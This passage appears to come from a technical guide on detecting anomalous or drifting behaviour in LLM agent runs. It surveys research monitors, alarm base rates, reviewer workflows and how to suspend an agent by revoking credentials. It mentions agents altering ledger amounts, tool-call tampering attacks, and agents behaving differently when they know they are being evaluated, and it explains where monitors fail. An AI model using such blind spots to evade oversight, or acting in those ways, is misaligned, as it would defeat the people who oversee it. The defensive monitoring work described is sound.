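To catch a single harmful act that leaves the counts unchanged, a detector has to examine the run itself, starting with the order of its steps.

### Short sequences of steps

The idea comes from security work on ordinary programs. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996), Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues recorded the system calls of programs such as the mail server sendmail. A system call is a request to the operating system, for example to open a file. They moved a short window along each recording and stored which calls followed which. A program in normal use produced a fairly small and stable set of these patterns, and several known attacks produced others. The method ignored the arguments of each call and needed no description of any attack.

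Suppose the invoice agent's trusted runs follow two paths. When it finds a match, it reads the invoice, looks up the supplier, searches the ledger and updates the entry. When it doesn't, it searches a second time and exports the invoice to a file for the accounts team. A new run has five steps: read, look up, search, update, export. A window of three steps gives this result:

| Steps in the window | Present in trusted runs? |
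|---|---|
| Read, look up, search | Yes |
| Look up, search, update | Yes |
| Search, update, export | No |

The agent normally uses all of these tools, and many normal runs end with an export. But it has never exported a file after updating the ledger, so one of the three windows is new. This shows only that the run is unusual, so someone should open the file, which might contain other suppliers' bank details or might be a harmless copy of the matched invoice.

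Agents are harder to monitor this way than conventional programs because their normal paths vary more. A conventional program can produce only the sequences its code allows, so a moderately long recording covers most of them. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,730 different paths in 2,000 runs of the coding agent SWE-agent, and 82% of the runs followed a path that no other run took. Agents that handled telephone customers in the tau2-bench simulation took only five paths in 1,824 runs. An invoice agent whose code fixes the order of steps would be closer to the tau2-bench agents.

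The length of the window matters too. There are 64 possible three-step windows with four tools but 13,824 with 24 kinds of step, and many harmless ones will be missing from any baseline. A longer window can catch unusual orders of steps that a shorter one misses, but it also flags more normal runs.

### State machines

Cho and colleagues avoid many of these false alarms by looking only at pairs of consecutive steps. Their program reduces each message in a trace to a label, such as the name of a tool. It creates one state for each label, plus a starting state, and draws an arrow wherever one label directly followed another in the recorded runs. It then deletes any arrow based on a single occurrence, unless it is the only arrow out of its state.

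In the invoice example, the machine has an arrow from search to update but none from update to export, so it rejects the new run at its last step. But it would accept forty searches in a row, because one search sometimes follows another in trusted runs.

The researchers built machines for twelve public sets of traces. Each machine had between 7 and 43 states and allowed nearly every step in runs that were not used to build it. It also allowed nearly every step in failed runs. The share of allowed steps predicted failure about as well as guessing, with an area under the curve of about 0.5. The area under the curve is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen faulty run a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, so a perfect detector has a value of 1. The researchers built the machines from failed runs as well as successful ones, which probably explains much of this result.

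A probability on each arrow makes the machine more useful. The surprise of a step is

−log₂ P(next step | current step).

Suppose that after a search the invoice agent updates an entry 90% of the time, searches again 8% of the time and exports a file 2% of the time. An update then has a surprise of 0.15 bits, another search 3.6 bits and an export 5.6 bits. A run with forty searches would have a high average surprise, even though the machine allows every step.

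Cho and colleagues combined surprise scores with other measurements, such as how often a run visited each state, and trained a classifier on runs with known outcomes. Its area under the curve was 0.799 on SWE-agent and 0.941 on the telephone customers. On SWE-agent, structural measurements reached 0.790 and run length alone only 0.659, so the classifier relied on more than run length. The state machine itself contributed less. In a matched comparison, measurements from the machine reached 0.813, and ordinary measurements of the sequence reached 0.793.

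They also tested a simple monitor for stopping bad runs early. It flags a run that has visited a minimum number of different states and keeps returning to earlier ones. On SWE-agent, it reached an F1 score of 0.904 after seeing about a third of the run. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged runs that really fail, with recall, the share of failing runs that the monitor flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

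The score is high largely because 84.3% of these SWE-agent runs failed. Cho and colleagues point out that flagging every run would have scored 0.914. The monitor's precision was 85.9% and its recall 95.5%. These figures imply that it also flagged about 84% of the successful runs, so a company that stopped every flagged run would lose most of its successful ones.

A single machine built from the traces of four language models fitted each model perfectly in the tau2-bench tasks. Within those tasks, the order of steps seems to depend more on the tools and instructions than on the model. An updated model could therefore drift, for example by starting to change amounts in the ledger, without adding a new arrow to the machine.

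### Checking whether the steps make sense together

An agent can follow its usual order of steps and still do the wrong thing for a particular invoice. For example, if it updates an entry after a search that found nothing, the order looks normal but the update has no basis. *TRACEAEGIS* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) therefore checks the order of the steps first, then their meaning.

The program TraceAegis analyses normal traces and arranges the tools in levels, with the tools on one level leading to those on the next. Tools that normally appear in either order share a level. One test agent, which directs patients to hospital departments, may consult orthopaedics and psychiatry in either order for a patient with ankle pain and psychological distress. TraceAegis splits such a trace into two short units, one for each department, so neither order causes an alarm.

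A language model then summarises the conditions under which each unit normally occurs, such as a knee or arm complaint before a referral to orthopaedics. For the invoice agent, a condition might be that an update comes only after a search has returned exactly one entry with the right order number and amount. TraceAegis flags a run if it contains an unfamiliar unit or breaks a condition.

The researchers generated 1,300 normal traces and 300 abnormal ones for each of two agents, the hospital agent and one that files purchase requests. Half of the abnormal traces had steps in an unfamiliar order, and the other half had a familiar order but the wrong content. With DeepSeek-V3 as its language model, TraceAegis caught 289 of the 300 abnormal hospital traces. Its F1 score was 0.965, compared with 0.850 when DeepSeek-V3 judged the traces on its own. On purchase requests, the F1 score was 0.932 with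 TraceAegis and 0.842 without it.

Much of the gain came from the levels. Without them, the hospital score fell to 0.756, because the model summarised several different activities in one muddled rule. Removing the conditions reduced it only to 0.908. The choice of language model also mattered. With the smaller Gemma 3 27B, TraceAegis scored 0.814 on the hospital agent and 0.739 on purchase requests.

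TraceAegis also did well in a test at a technology company, where it flagged 132 of 140 runs in which testers had altered the usual path of an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. In one of them, the agent wrote its report before verifying its findings. Liu and colleagues give no false-positive rate (the share of normal runs flagged) for this test, so it is hard to say how much work the alarms would create. All three agents follow a set workflow, as the invoice agent does, so the results may not carry over to a coding agent that rarely takes the same path twice.

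### Predicting a violation a few steps ahead

Most of these methods flag a run after something unusual has happened. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) estimates how likely a run is to end in a violation, with the aim of flagging the run earlier.

The monitor tracks the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve rules convert this record into one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. For example, reading sensitive data puts a run at mild or above. If the agent then makes an irreversible network request, such as sending an email, the run is rated violated and stays at that level.

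The researchers treat the sequence of levels as a Markov chain, which means that the chance of moving to another level depends only on the current one. They estimate these chances from past runs and put them in a matrix P. The chance of a violation within h steps, starting from level i, is then

[Pʰ] at row i, column "violated".

In their data, a run at mild had a 13% chance of a violation on the next step, a 74% chance of staying at mild and a 13% chance of moving to elevated, from which the chance of a violation was 7% per step. The chance of a violation within two steps is therefore

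0.13 + 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07 ≈ 0.24.

The chance of a violation within five steps is 46%. The chances differ so much between kinds of task that the monitor uses a separate matrix for each. In research and communication tasks, a run at the mild level had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. In system administration and debugging, the chance stayed below 5% at every level.

Dhodapkar and Pishori ran Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated office and technical tasks and collected 357 traces. They built the matrices from 285 traces and tested the monitor on the other 72, 38 of which contained a violation.

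| Monitor | Violations detected | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Markov model | 94.7% | 11.8% |
| Claude Haiku as judge, seeing one step at a time | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| The same judge, also seeing the three latest steps | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| Keyword rules | 44.7% | 55.9% |

The Markov monitor caught 36 of the 38 violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened, and wrongly flagged 4 of the 34 safe runs. With so few safe runs, its actual false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 27%.

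The comparison with the judge favours the monitor, because the same twelve rules define the monitor's risk levels and decide which runs count as violations. The rules are based on which tool the agent used, not what it sent. If an agent removed all the personal details from a report before emailing it, the run could still count as a violation, and a judge that correctly let the email through would get a worse score. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that the rules may have inflated the number of violations.

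An even simpler monitor, one that looked only at the kind of run, would have done about as well. All 100 research and communication runs contained a violation, as did 80 of the 100 runs that handled data, but only six of the 157 technical runs did. Across the full set of traces, flagging every run of the first two kinds would catch 180 of the 186 unsafe runs, a detection rate of 96.8%, and flag 20 of the 171 safe runs, a false-positive rate of 11.7%. The test therefore gives little evidence that the Markov model can distinguish safe from unsafe runs of the same kind.

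The invoice company needs this distinction because all its runs are of the same kind. The ledger contains bank details, so every run would reach "mild" when the agent read it. If the agent then emailed an unmatched invoice to the accounts team, as its purpose statement requires, the rules would probably record a violation. The company would have to write rules that account for the recipient and the content, then estimate the chances again from its own runs.

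### Training a model on faulty traces

A language model can learn to check traces from examples of good and bad runs, but it is hard to find enough bad ones with the faulty step marked. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, made their own from successful traces in an existing collection. They inserted an error at a chosen step and had a strong language model write the rest of the run as if the error had happened. Because they chose the step, they knew where each error was.

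The errors fall into three groups. In the invoice example, the agent might search for the wrong order number, repeat a search, or carry on after the ledger had shown that the invoice was already matched. Pairing each faulty trace with its original gave 63,484 traces, half of them normal. People reviewed 500 of these and agreed with the labelled kind of error in 96.2% of cases and with its location in 94.5%.

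The researchers used nine-tenths of the traces to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and the rest to test it. The trained checker, TrajAD, had an average F1 score of 81.8% across normal and faulty runs, compared with 70.4% for the same model without training. Training improved error location much more. TrajAD identified the right step and gave a roughly correct description of the error in 53.8% of cases, compared with at most 9.1% for the untrained models. Once the faulty step is identified, the agent can return to the point just before it instead of repeating the whole task.

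Liu and colleagues conclude that general-purpose models fail at this regardless of size. Their evidence doesn't support such a broad claim, because the largest model they tested had eight billion parameters, and companies now use far larger models for their agents.

The artificial errors are a more serious limitation. In a faulty trace, a different model wrote everything after the error, so TrajAD may have learned to detect a change of style that real faults don't produce. The company could test for this by giving the checker invoice runs that clerks had found to be wrong.

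### Distance from successful runs

Naturally occurring failures are usually too rare to train a detector on, but successful runs are plentiful. A detector can instead learn what successful runs look like and measure how much a new run differs from them.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, do this with the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing its input. They record these just before the agent chooses each step. From trusted runs, they calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each number. If h is the list of d activations at a new step, its distance from normal is

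z = √( (1/d) Σ ((hᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ)² ).

A run's score is the largest z among its steps. The company would flag runs that score higher than, say, 90% of trusted runs, which sets the false-positive rate at about 10%. The company needs no examples of failure to set this threshold.

The researchers looked for silent failures, in which an agent leaves a task undone but reports no error and replies fluently. Their agent, running on Llama 3.1 8B, served simulated airline and retail customers in the tau-bench benchmark, where success depends on the final state of a database. Of 660 runs, 64 succeeded. The table gives the area under the curve for several detectors.

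| What the detector used | All runs | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance of internal activations | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.794 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
| Distance of the text in meaning | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.612 |
| A judge model's confidence that the run had failed | 0.433 | 0.417 | 0.521 |

Counting steps worked almost as well as reading the activations on airline tasks, but far worse on retail tasks. In the main paper, Naagarajan and Streif show that the activations' advantage over transcript length is unlikely to be due to chance, but they do not report the same test against step count. With only 64 successful runs, the size of the activations' smaller advantage over step count is uncertain.

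The activation score may also depend partly on transcript length, since a longer run has more steps and so more chances to produce one large distance. When the researchers removed the part of the score that length could predict, the area fell from 0.787 to 0.679. In a separate analysis that left out every run with a tool error, the area was 0.624, which is not much better than guessing.

The judge, a 24-billion-parameter version of Mistral, labelled 99% of the runs failures, and its confidence separated failures from successes no better than chance. It was given only the conversation, and a successful run could end with the same polite transfer to a human as a failed one. The test used one fairly small model with one prompt, but Naagarajan and Streif cite a broader study on a related benchmark in which none of five judges, each with five prompting strategies, exceeded 0.65. A judge for the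 invoice agent should at least be given the ledger entry as well as the agent's message. Using ordinary code to compare the entry with the invoice would be better.

In a comparison on another set of runs, the text detector's area fell unexpectedly from 0.805 to 0.547 when the researchers changed the model that played the customer but kept the same agent. The change did not hurt the activation detector. But a company that rents its model over a network usually cannot read the activations, so it may have to rely on the steps and the text.

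### Detectors never compared with run length

If counting steps can reach 0.716, a more elaborate detector should have to beat that score. The tests of TraceAegis, SafetyDrift and TrajAD did not include this comparison. Their baselines were mostly language models acting as judges, which may be easy to beat.

In the TraceAegis data, normal hospital traces averaged 4.67 steps, while abnormal traces averaged 3.41 steps if their order was unfamiliar and 6.63 if it was familiar. A rule that flagged unusually short or long traces might therefore have caught many of the abnormal ones. Liu and colleagues do not report how much the lengths varied within each group, so it is impossible to calculate how many. In TrajAD's data, about a third of the faulty traces contain inserted loops or detours, which make them longer than the originals.

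These detectors may still measure more than length. TraceAegis lost much of its accuracy when the researchers removed its levels, even though the traces stayed the same length. It remains unknown how much better each detector is than a simple length count.

A faulty run can be longer or shorter than normal, so the count has to allow for both. Failing airline runs in tau-bench tended to be longer than successful ones, while failing retail runs were slightly shorter. Cho and colleagues found that failed SWE-agent runs looped about twice as often as successful ones, but in WebArena, where agents use websites, successful runs looped more. The invoice company should therefore compare a run's length only with the baseline for the same type of invoice.

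### How the choice of test runs inflates scores

A detector can also score well because its test runs resemble its training runs too closely. Zavrak (2026) measured this effect in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*. The main data set covered 80 tasks, such as managing a calendar or searching the web, and contained 605 normal runs and 3,797 runs in which an attacker had tampered with tool inputs or outputs.

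Zavrak first divided the runs at random, so runs of the same task could appear in both training and testing. Zavrak then repeated the test with all the runs of each task in either training or testing. The detector used either metadata, such as the tool's name and the length of its response, or the content of the arguments and responses.

| Information used | Area with a random split | Area on unseen tasks |
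|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Content | 0.992 | 0.891 |

The metadata detector looked useful with a random split, but much of what it had learned was which tools belonged to which task. It was not much better than guessing on unseen tasks. The content detector also lost accuracy but remained useful. A standard method based on decision trees did even better with the content, reaching 0.975 on unseen tasks, so a complicated neural network was unnecessary.

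Even with the split by task, a detector that reads content might spot attacks partly by recognising one model's way of writing, because all the attacks targeted a single language model while the normal runs came from eight. Zavrak checked that the metadata did not reveal which model had produced a run, but could not rule this out for the content. The best area was only 0.784 on ATBench, a different set of traces with subtler attacks and shorter runs.

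The test of TrajAD has a similar problem, since the same tasks appear in its training and test data. Liu and colleagues therefore trained another version without any tasks set in simulated physical environments, then tested it on those tasks. Its F1 score for detection was 83.1%, almost the same as the 83.8% of a version that had trained on them, but its success at locating errors was lower, at 38.3% compared with 52.5%. This is good evidence that detection carries over to new tasks, but the researchers inserted errors in the same way throughout, so it doesn't show that the checker would recognise errors that arise naturally.

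The invoice agent has only one task, so the company needs to divide its runs differently. It could train the detector on runs from January to June and test it on runs from July, or hold out several suppliers for testing. If it shuffled all the runs together, the detector might appear to recognise the fault when it had only recognised a supplier whose invoices had caused trouble before.

### Run monitors in deployment

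Some cloud providers now offer monitoring of agent runs as a service. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a system that first uses statistical methods and small machine-learning models to pick out unusual sessions. A more compute-intensive analysis then examines those sessions and gives a verdict with an explanation in plain language. The system can then inspect individual tool calls and the history of their parameters.

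This arrangement saves money because the expensive analysis covers only a fraction of the sessions, but the service cannot detect anything that the first layer misses. Google Cloud gives no detection or false-positive rates for that layer or for the complete system.

The service looks for problems such as misuse of tools, abuse of privileges, endless loops and excessive use of computing resources. The category closest to behavioural drift covers agents that abandon their declared role or depart from their instructions. It presumably works best if the instructions state the role precisely, because an instruction like "Help with invoices" would give the analysis little to compare a run with.

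A company has to request access to the service and then turn it on for each agent. The agent must run on Google's platform, use Google's Python development kit and keep its logs in the United States. Those logs must include the agent's prompts and responses, which in the invoice example would contain suppliers' details. A European company might be unable to accept these terms.

Google Cloud analyses the logs separately from the live agent, in what it calls near real time. The agent therefore doesn't have to wait for the analysis, but it may finish an action before an alarm arrives. A delay of a few minutes is acceptable for a wrong match mark, because a clerk can remove it, but an exported file may already have left the company by then.

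Cho and colleagues report that replaying a whole trace through a state machine takes about 0.006 milliseconds, so the program running the invoice company's agent could check each step against the known sequences before carrying it out. If an export came straight after an update, the program could hold the file until a clerk had looked at it. The slower content analysis could run afterwards on all the other steps.

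## Deciding what an alarm means and responding to it

A clerk who opens a held file will usually find nothing wrong with it, because faulty runs are rare and even a good detector flags far more normal runs than faulty ones. The company has to plan for these false alarms before it decides what an alarm should trigger.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the invoice agent carries out 1,000 runs a day and 1% of them are faulty. The detector catches 63.2% of faulty runs and wrongly flags 10% of normal ones. Naagarajan and Streif report these rates for a detector that adds together scores for a model's activations, its text and its tool errors. It flags about six of the 10 faulty runs and 99 of the 990 normal ones. If π is the share of runs that are faulty, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

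precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)),

which comes to 0.06. About 94 of every 100 flagged runs are normal. If 5% of runs were faulty, the detector would flag about 32 faulty runs and 95 normal ones, and its precision would be 0.25. In the researchers' own test data, its precision was 0.978, but only because 144 of the 165 runs had failed.

*The Base-rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) argues that the false-alarm rate limits the performance of software that watches for break-ins. It gives the example of a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having the disease, because false positives among the many healthy people outnumber the real cases.

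*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) finds that the problem remains and that people still lack a clear idea of how low a false-alarm rate has to be. By the formula, if 1% of the invoice agent's runs are faulty, the detector can flag only about 0.6% of normal runs for half of its alarms to be real. It would still have to catch 63.2% of the faulty runs at that much stricter threshold.

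*The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites measurements by Yang and colleagues at a security operations centre, a team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks. The centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01%, or roughly two to 13 a day, corresponded to true attacks. Another 27% were failed attempts. In 49% of cases, the rule correctly matched the activity it was written to detect, but the activity had a business justification. A better detector would not remove these alerts, because recognising them as harmless requires knowledge of the business.

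### Reducing the reviewer's workload

The table applies rates from Naagarajan and Streif's data to the invoice agent's 1,000 daily runs. If the clerk needs three minutes for each flagged run, reviewing 105 of them takes more than five hours a day. The company can reduce that time by raising the threshold or by requiring two signals to agree.

| Rule for flagging a run | Faulty runs flagged, of 10 | Normal runs flagged, of 990 | Precision |
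|---|---|---|---|
| Combined score, set to flag 20% of normal runs | 7.1 | 198 | 0.03 |
| Combined score, set to flag 10% | 6.3 | 99 | 0.06 |
| Combined score, set to flag 5% | 5.8 | 50 | 0.10 |
| Activations and text both flag it | 4.3 | 10, if their false alarms are independent | 0.30 |

The clerk should start with the highest scores. The 5% threshold gives her about 55 runs, including nearly six faulty ones. The 10% threshold adds another 50 runs but only 0.6 faulty ones, about as many as in 50 runs picked at random. After checking the first 55, she would do better to sample runs that the detector passed, since these can reveal kinds of fault it misses. Naagarajan and Streif likewise recommend using such a monitor to rank runs for human review, not to replace it.

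Combining signals helps a little. At the 5% threshold, activations alone caught 47.2% of failures and the combined score caught 57.6%, which would mean catching one more faulty invoice run a day for the same number of false alarms. Raising an alarm only when two signals flag the same run could help much more. Activations and text both flagged 62 of the 144 failures when each had a false-positive rate of 10%. If their false alarms are independent, only 1% of normal runs would set off both. Naagarajan and Streif do not report how often the two flag the same normal run. If they always flag the same ones, all 99 false alarms remain and precision is only 0.04, so the company should measure the overlap on its own trusted runs. All these rates are rough because the thresholds are based on only 21 successful runs.

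Repeated alarms are stronger evidence of a fault than a single alarm, because each one multiplies the odds of a fault by r/f, which is 6.32 here. Suppose that for one supplier in a hundred, the agent mishandles every invoice. One flagged run raises the chance that a given supplier is affected from 1% to 6%, a second in a row raises it to 29%, and a third to 72%. This assumes that false alarms are independent, which is doubtful if the supplier uses an odd layout that makes every normal run look unusual.

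Waiting for a second or third alarm before responding is a long-standing compromise in security. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that acting on every signal is too costly and that ignoring signals makes a detector useless, so it proposes waiting-time policies. Waiting is acceptable only if the agent can do little harm in the meantime. A day without alarms also proves little, because a detector that compares runs with a baseline does not flag behaviour that stays within it.

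### Telling harmful drift from legitimate change

A detector can only show that a run was unusual. To find out whether it was harmful, the reviewer can work through these steps:

1. Compare the trace with the ledger's own log to confirm what the agent did. The fault may be in the logging.
2. Look for a new model, prompt, tool, supplier or type of task that arrived at about the same time.
3. Compare the agent's actions with its purpose statement, even if step 2 has turned up a cause.
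4. Check whether the run touched any resource that trusted runs never use, or reached a familiar one by a new route.
5. Send the findings to the agent's owner, who decides whether the new behaviour is acceptable.

The third step matters because a known cause explains a change without justifying it. These invented cases show how the answers combine.

| What the reviewer finds | What it probably means | Next step |
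|---|---|---|
| A supplier has a new order-number format. Searches per run have doubled, but every marked entry is correct | Legitimate change | Rebuild the baseline for that supplier's invoices |
| Since a model update, the agent has been altering amounts to make invoices match | Harmful drift with a known cause | Withdraw the update permission and restore the previous model |
| Nothing has changed, but one run read a storage bucket that no trusted run had used | An attack, or a credential the agent found | Suspend the agent and trace the route |
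| Clerks have started asking the agent to correct amounts | A new function that nobody approved | Stop the corrections until the owner has decided |

The last case is easy to approve without scrutiny because the agent is doing what people asked. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a role with broad read access. The work then expands to fixing the problems the agent finds, and the team grants wider permissions than it intended without rethinking the role. Microsoft advises companies to require new approval whenever a workflow changes materially. If the head of accounts payable does want the invoice agent to correct amounts, the company should change the purpose statement first, then the role, and then the baseline.

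After a false alarm, the clerk may want to exclude similar runs from future alerts. *The Exclusion Ratchet* reports that such exclusions accumulate and persist in collections of detection rules. If the clerk excluded extra searches on one supplier's invoices, the exclusion would still hide those searches after the supplier had fixed its order numbers, when they might indicate a real fault. Each exclusion should therefore have an owner and an expiry date.

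Naagarajan and Streif also warn that someone could deliberately misuse a monitor that is inexpensive to run, using it to find failing runs and drop them instead of reporting them. They recommend keeping the alerts in the audit trail, so that removing or filtering one leaves a record.

### When to rebuild the baseline, and who approves it

A baseline can go out of date even if nobody has done anything wrong. Naagarajan and Streif tested this by changing their airline agent's sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. They had built the baseline from runs in which the model always chose the most likely word. They then raised the temperature to 0.7 and produced 150 new runs, of which 41 succeeded.

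| Runs being scored | Baseline | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | Original | 0.818 |
| Agent at the higher temperature | Original, now stale | 0.793 |
| Agent at the higher temperature | Rebuilt from its own successful runs | 0.814 |

The stale baseline caused only a small loss, and rebuilding the baseline recovered most of it. There were so few successful runs that chance could explain a difference of this size. The test was also mild, because the model, the prompt and the tools stayed the same. Elsewhere in the paper, Naagarajan and Streif caution that a baseline does not stay valid when the agent changes, and they recommend periodic checks.

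The area under the curve measures only how well the detector ranks runs. Suppose a new model moves all of the invoice agent's runs, good and bad, further from the old baseline by the same amount. The ranking would stay the same, but a threshold meant to flag 10% of normal runs might now flag 40%. So the company should check the false-positive rate after every update, even if the ranking still looks good.

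The company should build a new baseline for each new version of the agent, for each new type of task, and whenever the agent's named owner has accepted a change in its behaviour. A rise in alarms is not a sufficient reason for a new baseline, because harmful drift also causes more alarms. The owner should approve each new baseline after a clerk has checked a sample of the runs in it. Neither the developers nor the person who reviews the alarms should approve it alone, because a more permissive baseline would make their work easier. The company should keep the old baseline so that it can measure how much the agent's behaviour has changed over a year.

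How carefully someone has to vet the new runs depends on the detector. Naagarajan and Streif mixed failed runs into the trusted set until they made up 30% of it. The area under the curve barely changed for the activation detector, from 0.842 to 0.849, but fell from 0.857 to 0.753 for the text detector. The activation baseline averages over steps, and most steps in a failed run look normal. The text baseline has one entry per run, so each failed run adds its unusual wording directly.

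The activation detector's area also stayed between 0.81 and 0.84 with as few as five trusted runs. Five runs are enough to estimate an average but not to set a threshold, because even with 20 runs, the most unusual 10% is only two. Until the company has enough runs of the new version, a clerk can approve each ledger update.

### Matching the response to the agent's reach

Someone has to decide what the agent may do while the review is under way. Let p be the chance that the alarm is real, L the loss the agent could cause before the review ends, and C the cost of suspending it. Suspension is worthwhile if

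pL > C.

Suppose p, the probability that an alarm is real, is 0.06, and suspending an agent for the day costs $300 in delayed work. An agent that can only read the ledger and write internal reports might cause $500 of wasted effort before the clerk gets to the alarm. The expected loss is $30, so the company should let the agent run and review the alarm. An agent that can pay suppliers might send $50,000 to the wrong account. The expected loss is then $3,000, so the company should suspend the agent at once, even though the alarm is probably false.

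In Narayanan and Nagaraj's two-stage rule, the size of the drift determines whether the response is review or quarantine. The rule could use a lower quarantine threshold for agents that can do more damage.

The loss L depends on everything the agent can reach, not just on its own role. A reading agent that handles suppliers' bank details and can also send email needs nearly as fast a response as one that makes payments, because the company can't undo a disclosure.

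But if the detector raises 105 alarms a day, suspending the payment agent every time would leave it permanently switched off. The company could instead hold only the payment in the flagged run, and suspend the agent if several alarms indicate the same problem or if a run breaks a written expectation. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) lists other partial responses, such as lowering a spending limit, requiring a person's approval, clearing the agent's context or ending only the affected task. Shajari also notes that one odd observation does not prove a failure, since an agent may have good reason to revise a decision, but that a single severe and credible one can justify intervening.

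### What keeps running after a suspension

Disabling the agent's identity stops it from getting new tokens, but a service may still accept tokens the agent already has. Tokens that expire after five minutes keep this period short. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* gives lifetimes of 15 minutes to 36 hours. When a program assumes a role, its session lasts one hour by default, but customers can extend it to 12, so an agent could keep working for up to 12 hours after the company disables its identity.

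According to AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials*, nobody can cancel these credentials once AWS has issued them, but AWS evaluates their permissions again at every request. An administrator can therefore make them useless by changing the role. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes how to do this by attaching a policy named AWSRevokeOlderSessions. It denies every request whose credentials date from before a chosen moment:

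```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Deny",
    "Action": "*",
    "Resource": "*",
    "Condition": {
      "DateLessThan": { "aws:TokenIssueTime": "2026-10-07T09:05:00Z" }
    }
  }]
}
```

If the invoice agent got its session at 09:00, its next request fails. But the policy doesn't affect a session that starts at 09:06, so the company first has to stop the agent from assuming the role again. Otherwise the platform may renew the credentials, and the agent will carry on after a brief interruption.

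The deny policy also applies to everyone who uses the role, so if several programs share the role, the policy will stop all of them. AWS describes how to revoke only particular users' sessions through access policies and organisation-wide controls. Neither the agent nor anything it can reach should have permission to remove the deny policy.

The policy doesn't apply to long-term keys. As AWS explains, only requests signed with temporary credentials carry an issue time, so the policy's condition never matches a long-term key. The company has to replace any long-term key that the agent could read, including keys for outside services such as the payments provider. It also has to revoke sessions on the other roles in the agent's total reach, because a deny on the agent's own role doesn't affect a session the agent has already opened under another role.

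Other agents may continue a suspended agent's work. Zhou and Zhang note that a delegated agent can carry on after its parent has changed the plan, and that a cached result can remain after the permission to read its source has ended. If the invoice agent has passed a scan to a text-recognition agent, that second agent has its own token and may not have been notified of the suspension.

But stopping every delegated agent can interrupt unrelated work. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a system that withdraws individual links in a graph of who has delegated to whom. A shared agent keeps its access as long as one independent path of authorisation remains. If the expenses team also uses the text-recognition agent, the agent could keep reading expense receipts but no longer read invoices.

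Operations the agent has already submitted may still complete. A payment may be waiting in a queue, or the bank may have accepted it without its confirmation reaching the company. The company should ask the bank which payments went through before anyone resubmits one.

A full suspension of the invoice agent might therefore go as follows:

1. Stop new runs from starting, and save the traces of those in progress.
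2. Disable the agent's identity so that it can't get new tokens.
3. Deny existing sessions on its role and on the other roles it could have assumed.
4. Replace every fixed key it could read.
5. Stop its delegated tasks and cancel the operations waiting in queues.
6. Compare the traces with each service's log and reverse any wrong changes.

Once data has left the company, the company cannot retrieve it. If the agent emailed suppliers' bank details to an outsider, the company can only warn the suppliers and watch for fraudulent payment requests.

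Microsoft wants companies to build a fast shutdown that invalidates credentials and tokens, and to test it as they would any other feature. The test should include disabling the identity, replacing credentials and repairing common kinds of damage, such as unintended writes. A company that runs this test may discover before an incident that another job, such as nightly reporting, depends on the same role.

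### Permissions that depend on current evidence

Suspension waits for someone to react. Shajari proposes that an agent's permissions should instead follow from current evidence about it. Each piece of evidence has to pass two tests: it must still be valid, and it must apply to the present situation:

counts(e) ⇔ valid(e) ∧ applicable(e, present situation).

Suppose the company tested the invoice agent on 300 invoices in August, and the provider replaced the agent's model in October. The test record is still genuine, but it doesn't apply to the new model. The system therefore withdraws the claim that the agent matches invoices reliably. Under the company's policy, the agent might still be allowed to read invoices and propose matches while a clerk makes the updates. Passing a new test would restore the agent's permission to make updates, up to a limit the owner has set separately.

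The design also blocks a delayed operation if the agent's permissions have changed since the system approved it. Each change in permissions gets a new version number, which Shajari calls an epoch, and each approved operation carries the number that was current at approval. If the agent queues a payment under version 41 and an alarm then lowers the agent's payment limit, creating version 42, the gateway refuses the queued payment. The agent has to request approval again under the new limit.

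Shajari built a prototype around an open-source trading program with a simulated broker. In one scenario, market conditions moved outside those covered by the evidence, although the agent itself had not changed. Its order limit fell from $10,000 to $1,000, and it could no longer trade live, only propose simulated orders. It regained its permissions when the market returned to normal. Under a more tolerant policy, another configuration with the same evidence could still trade live, with a $5,000 limit. Changing a dashboard's colour theme had no effect.

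In another scenario, the agent tried to use an approval granted before its permissions were reduced, and the gateway rejected the order before it reached the broker. The test ran inside a program that Shajari controlled, so it doesn't show that a real bank or broker would refuse an operation that had already left the gateway when the permissions changed.

These tests show that the mechanism follows its rules in scenarios its designer wrote. Shajari did not test the part that matters most for drift, which is reducing an agent's permissions in response to evidence about its behaviour, and the prototype has no detector for behaviour that should trigger a reduction. He also did not compare the mechanism with a well-built conventional system that re-evaluates permissions when something changes. He acknowledges that an agent may behave differently when it can tell it is being evaluated, so even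 genuine, current evidence could overstate how well it behaves at work.

The main objection is that false alarms would stop legitimate work. If every flag from the invoice detector reduced the agent's permissions, 99 of the 105 reductions each day would be mistakes. Each reduction would also invalidate all the agent's pending approvals, including those for unrelated operations, because the prototype keeps a single version number for everything the agent may do.

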